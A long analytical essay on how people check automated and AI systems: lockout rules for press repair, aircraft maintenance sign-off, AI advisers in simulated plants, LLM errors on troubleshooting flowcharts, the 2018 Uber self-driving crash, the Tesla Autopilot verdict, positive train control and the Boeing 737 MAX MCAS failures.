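| Isolating energy | The procedure leaves out the accumulator | Try to start the press, test for voltage, drain the oil and read a pressure gauge |
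| Opening the machine | The raised ram drops when the oil escapes | Check that a solid block carries the ram's weight |
| Replacing the part | The old valve was sound, or the new one is the wrong type | Test the old valve on a bench and compare part numbers |
| Returning to service | The fault remains, or the ram moves the wrong way | Run the press with nobody near it |

Errors at the first two steps mainly endanger the technician, while errors at the last two mainly endanger whoever operates the press next.

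### The lockout rule

In the United States, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a federal workplace safety standard, determines who decides at the first step and sets a fixed sequence. Before anyone turns the machine off, an authorised employee must know what kinds of energy it holds, how much, and how to control them. After the shutdown, someone operates the devices, such as circuit breakers or line valves, that physically block each energy source. The authorised employee locks those devices and makes any stored energy safe, then must verify that the machine is isolated and de-energised before starting work.

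The standard defines an authorised employee as a person who locks or tags out a machine to service it. The duty to verify isolation therefore falls on someone who will be in danger if the machine is not isolated. According to an OSHA interpretation, when a crew shares a lockout, each authorised employee must still have the opportunity to verify the isolation.

Push buttons and selector switches do not count as isolating devices, so if the assistant could stop the press through its controller, the press would be off but not isolated. If a device cannot be locked, the employer may use a warning tag, but must teach workers that tags provide no physical restraint and may create a false sense of security. An "isolated" status on a tablet also provides no physical restraint.

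A lock also gives the technician unusually strong effective authority. A production manager who wants the press running cannot start it while the technician's lock is on the switch, whereas Adam Hart had to argue with a charge nurse to withhold the fluids. Normally only the employee who applied a lock may remove it. If that employee is unavailable, the employer may remove it, but must first verify that the employee is not on the site and make all reasonable efforts to contact them.

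Some faults show up only when the machine is running. To test it under power, the technician must clear away tools, move people out of the area and remove the locks, then isolate everything again before continuing work. An assistant that asks for live readings one at a time would make the technician repeat these steps for each reading, and he might be tempted to leave the locks off. It would be safer for the assistant to request all the live readings at once.

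### A test that does not depend on the assistant

The standard does not prescribe one way to verify isolation, but the employer's procedures must include specific requirements for testing the machine. Under Keene State College's published procedure, the employee tries the normal controls to confirm that the machine will not start. The voltage check is also useful because an open guard might keep a press from starting even though its wiring is live. When checking for voltage, the employee first verifies that the tester works, since a broken one shows no voltage even on a live wire.

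If an AI assistant's isolation procedure leaves out an accumulator because the manual does, a supervisor who checks the procedure against the manual would miss the omission. A technician with a pressure gauge could still detect the pressure. A check that uses the same document as the assistant is likely to miss errors that come from that document, while the reliability of a physical test depends mainly on the instrument and the person using it.

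Suppose, for illustration, that the instructions are wrong in one job in 100. If a supervisor reading the text misses 70 per cent of the errors, 700 jobs in 100,000 go ahead with an energy source still connected. If a test misses one error in 200, only five do. A second supervisor with the same manual would add little, since he would probably miss the same errors.

These figures assume that the technician does the test. If he skips it on one job in ten and relies on the approved text, errors get through about 15 times as often. An employer would therefore gain more from giving him time to test than from buying a better meter.

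Which test the technician chooses may still depend on the assistant. If its instructions mention only electricity, he could test correctly for voltage and still open a valve full of pressurised oil, so he has to know the machine's energy sources before he begins. The list of these sources should come from a survey of the actual press, which the factory updates whenever it modifies the machine, and the assistant should not be able to shorten the list.

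A test after the repair is harder to interpret, because an intermittent fault can stay hidden. If the press sticks on one start in 20, it has a 95 per cent chance of starting normally even when the technician has replaced the wrong part. One successful start is therefore weak evidence that the assistant was right, though it may feel like proof. If the fault were still present, the chance of every test start succeeding would fall below 5 per cent only after 59 starts.

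### Approving an aircraft for flight

Under the US federal regulation *Operation after maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, or alteration* (eCFR), nobody may operate an aircraft after maintenance until an authorised person has approved its return to service and someone has made the required record entry. If the work may have appreciably changed how the aircraft flies, a pilot must also fly it and check the work before it carries passengers. The operator can skip this flight only if ground tests or an inspection show conclusively that the work had no such effect.

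The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (2024) lists who may approve maintenance work, including certificated mechanics and organisations such as repair stations and airlines. Whoever approves the work signs for it and records a certificate number. The signature covers only the work performed, so a mechanic who signs for a new fuel pump does not vouch for the rest of the engine.

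A mechanic can sign for work without checking it, but some of the surrounding rules make this harder. An uncertificated person may do maintenance under a mechanic's supervision only if the mechanic personally watches as much of the work as necessary and is available in person. An AI assistant that guided a novice through a repair would not meet this requirement, however good its instructions.

Airlines must also have a second person perform certain inspections, because the eCFR's *Required inspection personnel* bars anyone from doing a required inspection of his own work. The Code of Federal Regulations requires airlines to have procedures that prevent anyone outside the inspection unit from overruling the inspector, except a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance. These rules assume that the two people can reach different conclusions. If the mechanic and the inspector both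 ask the same assistant what a correct installation looks like, one error could mislead both, as one camera image misled everyone who passed on the alert at Kenwood. The inspector should therefore have to measure or test something himself.

### Operators with an AI adviser in a simulated plant

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers in Turin and Dublin studied people's use of an AI's advice during plant faults. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. After an hour of training, each spent about an hour dealing with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Two groups had procedures on paper, and one of these had its alarms ranked by urgency. A third group had procedures on screen, and a fourth had both on-screen procedures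 and an AI that identified the fault and suggested what to do.

Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Participants who could not tell whether their actions were working also abandoned the recommended steps, sometimes for wrong ones. A technician who tests after each step is less likely to have this problem.

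Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators use their own judgment first and see the AI's suggestion only if they choose to. This resembles decide-first design, but they did not test it in any of their four arrangements.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 participants in the same simulated plant, about half of whom had the AI. Those with it reacted faster, dealt with alarms sooner, kept closer to the prescribed actions and reported less workload. But the plant recovered about equally well in both groups, and the AI group scored lower on overall performance. That score is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in one place by recovery time and in another by how correctly participants stabilised the plant.

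The AI group also had lower situation awareness, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) warn in a related paper, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, that situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system. Within the AI group, however, people who accepted more of the AI's suggestions tended to have higher situation awareness.

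The experiment could not show what happens when the AI's advice is wrong, because Abbas and colleagues treated its suggestions as ideal and measured participants partly by how closely they followed them. To guard against bad suggestions, they had one model calculate an exact setting for a control and showed it only if it fell within a second model's range of reasonable settings. This can catch an error in the first model, but both models use the plant's readings, so a faulty pressure sensor could cause errors in both. Someone at the tank with a separate gauge could discover the fault.

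### Language models that read the manual

An AI assistant must be able to read a factory's troubleshooting procedures before it can give advice from them. Many factories keep these procedures as flowcharts in scanned documents, and software that reads every box may still miss the arrows between them. *FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for extracting both from an electronics factory's diagrams. On its test set, the tool found 99 per cent of the boxes but only 55 per cent of the connections. About 86 per cent of the connections it proposed were correct.

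The researchers preferred missing connections to false ones because they expect human checkers to be better at filling a gap than at spotting a plausible mistake. This makes sense for a checker who has the original diagram, but a technician who sees only the finished instructions may not realise that the branch about releasing pressure is missing.

Even a complete flowchart does not cover everything a technician might notice. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,676 artificial conversations based on 50 industrial flowcharts. Each model received the whole flowchart and had to name the next step. When the technician's report matched the flowchart, the models chose the correct step 70 to 85 per cent of the time. Their success rates at recognising the end of a procedure ranged from 39 to 98.5 per cent.

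In half of the conversations, the technician also reported something the flowchart did not cover. The right response was to ask for clarification, redirect him or refer the problem to someone else. The models invented a step in 2 to 9 per cent of these cases. More often, in 16 to 67 per cent, they gave a real step from the flowchart that did not apply, an error the researchers call forced mapping.

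In the press repair, the technician might report a whining noise that is not in the flowchart, and the assistant might tell him to replace the pressure valve. If he checked the manual, he would find that step, correctly worded, and be falsely reassured. If he tested the old valve before replacing it, he could find that it was sound.

The median model of the ten suggested an inapplicable step after about 29 per cent of unexpected observations. If errors were independent, a job with three unexpected observations would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one such step. But one error tended to lead to another. After a mistake on an unexpected observation, the models chose the correct step on the next ordinary turn only 1 to 9 per cent of the time.

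The models usually recognised questions that had nothing to do with the repair. They did worst with symptoms that sounded like something in the flowchart, which are the symptoms a technician is most likely to mention. Instructing a model only to recognise such cases reduced the errors but left many. Larger and newer models were not consistently better. The ten models tested did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

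### Faster diagnosis and missing field evidence

Despite these errors, an assistant could help a technician who would otherwise work alone. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of tests for AI maintenance advice, notes that wind turbines and cooling equipment take considerable expertise to maintain, and that hospitals and data centres depend on some of this equipment. Monitoring software can flag an abnormal reading without showing the technician what to do about it, and at a remote site at night, someone who knows may be hours away.

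Abbas and colleagues summarise a test in which 32 graduate students had to identify the correct procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. A support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent. The students had backgrounds similar to those of new operators, who probably have the most to gain from such help.

Neither this test nor the Turin and Dublin experiments followed technicians through repairs on real machines. Gil de Avalle and colleagues had no records from an assistant in use, so they wrote artificial conversations in which the technician never acted on the bad advice or objected to it. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), people who work with the equipment rated an assistant's answers to six questions at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but there were only three raters. A rating shows whether an answer looks useful, and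 the press technician might well have given the top rating to the procedure that omitted the accumulator.

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) cites earlier work that judges technical answers partly by whether the steps are complete and in the right order. Order matters on the press because draining the oil protects the technician only if it is done before the valve is unbolted. But these criteria do not measure whether a technician can follow the steps while wearing gloves in a noisy factory.

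A factory could collect better evidence during ordinary repairs. Under decide-first design, the technician would also note what he found when he opened the machine and whether the replacement fixed the fault. The removed part can often show whether he or the assistant was right. These records would still miss some of the assistant's errors, because technicians might never open a machine that the assistant reports as healthy.

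## The test driver in the 2018 Uber crash

Unlike a maintenance technician, who has something to do at every step of a repair, the operator of a self-driving test car mostly has to watch, but must act within seconds if the car fails to. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, had been looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber.

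Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo SUV. When the system was on, it steered, braked and changed lanes along a route that Uber had mapped in advance. It detected obstacles with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NTSB investigators had the car's data and video of Vasquez.

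| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
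| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; an alarm sounds as the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

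### Why the car did not stop

The system detected Herzberg in time to stop but did not identify that she was crossing. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been. With no record of her movement, it treated her either as stationary or as a vehicle or bicycle continuing along the next lane. It therefore predicted, until 1.5 seconds before impact, that she would stay out of the car's path.

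The automated driving system also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this. Its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and had trained with motorised dummies on a closed course.

Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it was worried about false alarms. When the software concluded that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it held off for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The design relied on the operator in these urgent cases but didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

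Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the delay began, the car was about 70 feet from her, roughly the distance it needed to stop with full braking on that road. But Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase braking. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that braked immediately within those limits would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The system's failure to predict her path several seconds earlier contributed more to the crash than the delay did. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time.

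The worry about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months. But Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then limiting its tests to 25 mph.

### What Vasquez could have done

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her. An operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped before reaching her.

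In a police test there at night, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The test made a pedestrian easier to spot than in normal driving, because he was driving at 5 mph and knew there was someone to look for. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that nothing blocked the view and that the road was much better lit than it looks in the dashboard video, where Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the crash.

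Vasquez spent nearly 11 minutes of the 39-minute trip, or 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. The phone was out of the camera's view, but her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data show that she had last touched it 19 minutes earlier.

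The test driver had far more effective authority than most of the workers in the earlier cases. Touching the brake or turning the wheel would have given her control immediately. She did not have to persuade a charge nurse, as Adam Hart did, or inspect 126 miles of track before the end of her shift.

### Uber's earlier choices

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other sat alongside and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. This let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

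A second person might not have watched the road much better. In an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce. But Vasquez would have found it hard to stream a television show on a phone next to a colleague, and the colleague could have looked up during the five seconds when Vasquez was looking down.

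Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system on, varying Herzberg's movements. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British laboratory that restaged the crash also found that the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot. Uber solved the radar and braking problems within nine months of Herzberg's death.

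Uber's checks on its operators were poor too. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor. A supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video of each operator every week in less than three hours. If Vasquez usually looked down as often as she did that night, a ten-minute sample would almost certainly have shown it.

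The company should have expected its operators to stop watching. Researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB cites evidence that people detect a system's failures less well when it seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the automated system on. Uber required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake in case of an emergency, though she had little reason to expect one after so many trips.

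### One prosecution

The Maricopa County prosecutor had a conflict of interest because his office had previously worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The case therefore went to neighbouring Yavapai County, whose attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She did not elaborate, but recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. The police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019).

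In 2020 a grand jury in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury compared her conduct with the company's.

The NTSB compared the parties' roles in the crash, though its job is to find causes, not to assign legal blame. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. American law bars such reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

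Uber did not escape all consequences. It reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, as Fortune reported.

### The moral crumple zone

Critics think Vasquez became what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an action when that human had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. An Observer column on the blog Memex applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft and the Uber driver.

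Elish had already criticised the comfort people take from human-in-the-loop design, with its assurance that human judgment can always overrule the machine. In a talk abstract published by the University of Miami School of Law, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, she argued that people and machines share control in more complicated ways in practice, while legal and social ideas of responsibility still centre on one person in charge.

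The case against applying her idea to Vasquez is that Vasquez neglected her one essential duty, to watch the road. The reactor operators and the pilots were trying to understand confusing instruments, whereas Vasquez needed no instrument to see a woman crossing in front of her. Her phone began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not simply drifted after half an hour of monotony. Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video, and Uber could fire its drivers for using a phone at the wheel.

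This argument seems right about Vasquez's own responsibility. Someone with a clear view and a working brake does not fit Elish's description of a person with limited control. Boredom would also be an odd excuse, since she had accepted a job that was mostly monitoring and other people's lives depended on her doing it.

Uber was also negligent. Vasquez had no say in whether a second person sat beside her, whether the Volvo's emergency braking was on or whether her supervisor checked the video. Uber had caught 18 of its operators using phones, so it knew that some would not watch the road, yet it relied on one operator to handle every emergency that its software could not. Either Vasquez or Uber could have prevented the death without the other, so her negligence does not excuse the company's.

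Elish's idea therefore explains the outcome of the case better than it explains the crash. The public could easily understand a video of a woman looking at her lap, but the NTSB took 20 months to set out Uber's decisions about staffing and braking. Its report appeared eight months after Polk had cleared the company. She did not explain her reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether the report would have changed her mind.

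### Does accountability make people more careful?

Punishing a negligent operator may be fair even if it prevents nothing. But people often defend it by arguing that operators will watch more carefully if they know they will have to answer for a mistake.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a mild form of this claim in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They gave students a simulated flying task with a fallible automated aid and made some of them accountable for how they did. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who were not accountable. The researchers attributed omission errors, the kind Vasquez made, to lapses of vigilance.

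What people are accountable for seems to matter. Vasquez received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, and Uber based it on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria measures how much of a trip an operator spends looking at the road. An employer who rewards the number of miles driven or events recorded cannot expect the benefit that Skitka and her colleagues found when people were accountable for accuracy.

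A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, supports the same conclusion. Fifty-two students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

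Neither experiment closely resembles Vasquez's job. A student who expects to answer for a short session has good reason to concentrate until it ends, but an operator who works for months without an emergency has little reason to expect questions about any particular shift. An aid that is wrong one time in five also keeps people more alert than a car that almost never needs help. Mosier and colleagues found that accountability made no significant difference to the pilots they tested. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, finds surprisingly little research on accountability between people and automated systems.

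Vasquez was already accountable. She worked in front of a camera, nine colleagues had lost their jobs for breaking the rule she worked under, and she was subject to the same laws as any driver. This did not keep her eyes on the road, and the threat of a harsher sentence after a death probably would not have either, because few operators expect to kill anyone. A small but likely consequence might work better. Uber's new cars sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also limited time in that seat to four hours a shift and put a second person back in the car. The NTSB approved of these changes but had no data on how well they worked.

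### The Tesla verdict

Civil courts can divide blame, which the prosecution of Vasquez did not do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

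In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article relaying a report by the American site Electrek, puts the damages against Tesla at about $243 million. About $43 million is compensation and $200 million is punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone.

Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported on 9 November 2026). The victims' side answers in its brief that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (summarised in Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeals court had not ruled by 9 November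 2026, so the verdict could still be overturned.

Much of the appeal concerns what a manufacturer owes people who misuse its product. Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* that a manufacturers' association argues the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. That objection is weaker if carmakers could foresee the misuse, and in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash in Florida in which the driver had relied too much on automation, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways to detect and alert inattentive drivers.

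The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say that such large punitive damages discourage useful inventions. They want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million, three times Tesla's $43 million in compensation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that the threat of damages encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A Florida Senate bill to restrict the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026.

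McGee was not at work, so the verdict in his case is a limited guide to Vasquez's. He had chosen his car and could decide when to use Autopilot, and no employer set his hours or watched him through a camera. Employees usually have less choice about the systems they supervise, so the case for sharing the blame is stronger for them. Uber was both Vasquez's employer and the maker of the driving system. A hospital usually buys its software from another company, so a court dividing the fault for an emergency missed by a nurse might have to consider the nurse, the hospital and the software company. European law tries to define some of their duties before anyone is hurt.

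## Automatic train braking and the Boeing 737 MAX

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could work without anyone's approval, but Uber had switched it off. Her death is a good argument against always leaving the final decision to the worker. A worker may be distracted, asleep or ill when a decision is needed, and even an alert worker takes a second or two to respond.

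Even for alert workers, a right to refuse changes the outcome only when the worker and the machine disagree, so its value depends on who is right in those disagreements and how much harm each mistake does. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the worker is right, *S* the harm from a needless action by the machine, and *C* the harm from blocking a needed one. Letting the worker refuse is worthwhile when *q* > *C*/(*C* + *S*), by the rule used earlier for lift brakes. If a train collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the engineer driving the train would have to be right in more than 9,999 of every 10,000 disagreements, and it is hard to believe that anyone is that accurate.

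The answer changes if the machine can kill people by acting needlessly. *S* is then large too, and a worker who is right only some of the time may be well worth listening to. Automatic train braking and a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX illustrate the difference.

### How positive train control works

Railways have had devices that warn crews or stop trains since the early 1920s, as FRA's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2009) notes. Positive train control (PTC) is the modern American version. According to FRA (2022), it is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. It works in five steps:

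1. The system receives the train's movement authority, which sets how far the train may go, and the speed limits along the way.
2. It works out the train's position and speed, typically from satellite signals, wheel sensors and a stored map of the track.
3. It computes a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop or slow down in time.
4. It warns the engineer when the train gets close to that curve.
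5. If the engineer does not slow the train enough, it applies the brakes.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) explains that the system repeats the calculation continuously for each train. In the simplest case, a train that slows at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop from speed *v*. At 27 metres per second (about 60 mph) and an assumed 0.3 metres per second squared, that is 1,215 metres. A warning 15 seconds before the brakes must go on would come 405 metres earlier. At half the speed, the train needs about 304 metres to stop.

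If the brakes slowed the train at only 0.25 metres per second squared, less than the rate used in the software's calculations, the train would run 243 metres too far. The software therefore has to be designed for fairly poor brakes, and will sometimes stop a train that a skilled engineer would have stopped in time. The FRA (2021) listed a better braking algorithm among its plans for PTC.

The engineer still drives and can always brake earlier or harder than the system requires. Either the engineer or the system can stop the train without the other's approval. This reverses the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which nothing happens until a person approves it.

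On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the engineer had been sending text messages, against company rules, and that positive train control (PTC) would have stopped his train before the collision. The next month, Congress required PTC on main lines with regular passenger service and on the largest railroads' main lines that carry toxic gases. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress later allowed railroads up to five more years.

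PTC was working on all 57,536 required route miles by 29 December 2020, according to FRA's *Federal Railroad Administration Announces Landmark Achievement with Full Implementation* (2020). In 2021 the agency reported the systems' reliability as "well over 99%". This is good evidence that the equipment works, but it does not show how many accidents PTC has prevented. Neither would a count of the times it applied the brakes, because many engineers would have braked a moment later themselves. The case for PTC still depends mostly on how it works and on accidents like Chatsworth.

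The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* points out that the vast majority of railway deaths occur at level crossings or among trespassers, which PTC does not address. PTC also does not measure whether the rails are straight, so it could not have prevented the derailment near Joplin nine months after the system was complete.

### One sensor and a five-second refusal

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. This mattered when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was high, because a wing stalls if that angle becomes too large. To counter the engines' effect, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

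The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version of MCAS worked. MCAS pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

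Pilots who overrode MCAS with those switches therefore stopped it for only five seconds. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches, which also disconnected their own electric trim. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

### What the pilots saw

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's, and the first officer asked a controller to confirm their altitude.

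Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew countered the movement, and it happened again. They then lowered the flaps, which kept MCAS from operating, but raised them again almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, the nose-down movements came more than 20 times. The crew countered each one, but the last few only partly. The aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

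The pilots had no simple way to know what was pushing the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the crashes records that the company had rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They countered several movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew flew to their destination using the hand wheel. Pilots could evidently save the aircraft, but this crew worked out how partly by experiment. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, yet the aircraft took off again with the left sensor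 still reading too high.

On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered that the flight manual include a description of the repeated nose-down movements and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, a faulty left sensor set off MCAS soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off. The crew apparently did use the switches, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on their columns to stay level.

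The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds later, the stabiliser moved nose-down again and the aircraft began to dive. All 157 people on board died. The crew may have wanted the electric trim back to relieve the load on the columns. If so, their mistake had a sensible reason, because the switches that stopped the fault also disconnected the electric trim, which was the best tool for undoing the fault's effects.

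### What Boeing assumed

Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not. It classified this hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

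Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the test did not include the faulty sensor, so the column did not shake and the airspeed readings did not disagree. The test pilots had one problem to identify, whereas the pilots in both crashes had several at once. None of the three crews with the fault began the runaway stabiliser procedure when the stabiliser first moved.

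Drawing on preliminary accident reports, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The severity of a hazard determines how strict a system's requirements are, so the expected skill of the pilots helped justify a less demanding design. Morey and colleagues want hospitals to test people and AI together. The 737 MAX shows that such a test can still mislead if it leaves out the confusion a real failure causes.

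### What changed

Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent group of safety and flight-test experts who evaluated the redesign. MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column alone. Pilots must practise handling an MCAS failure in a simulator.

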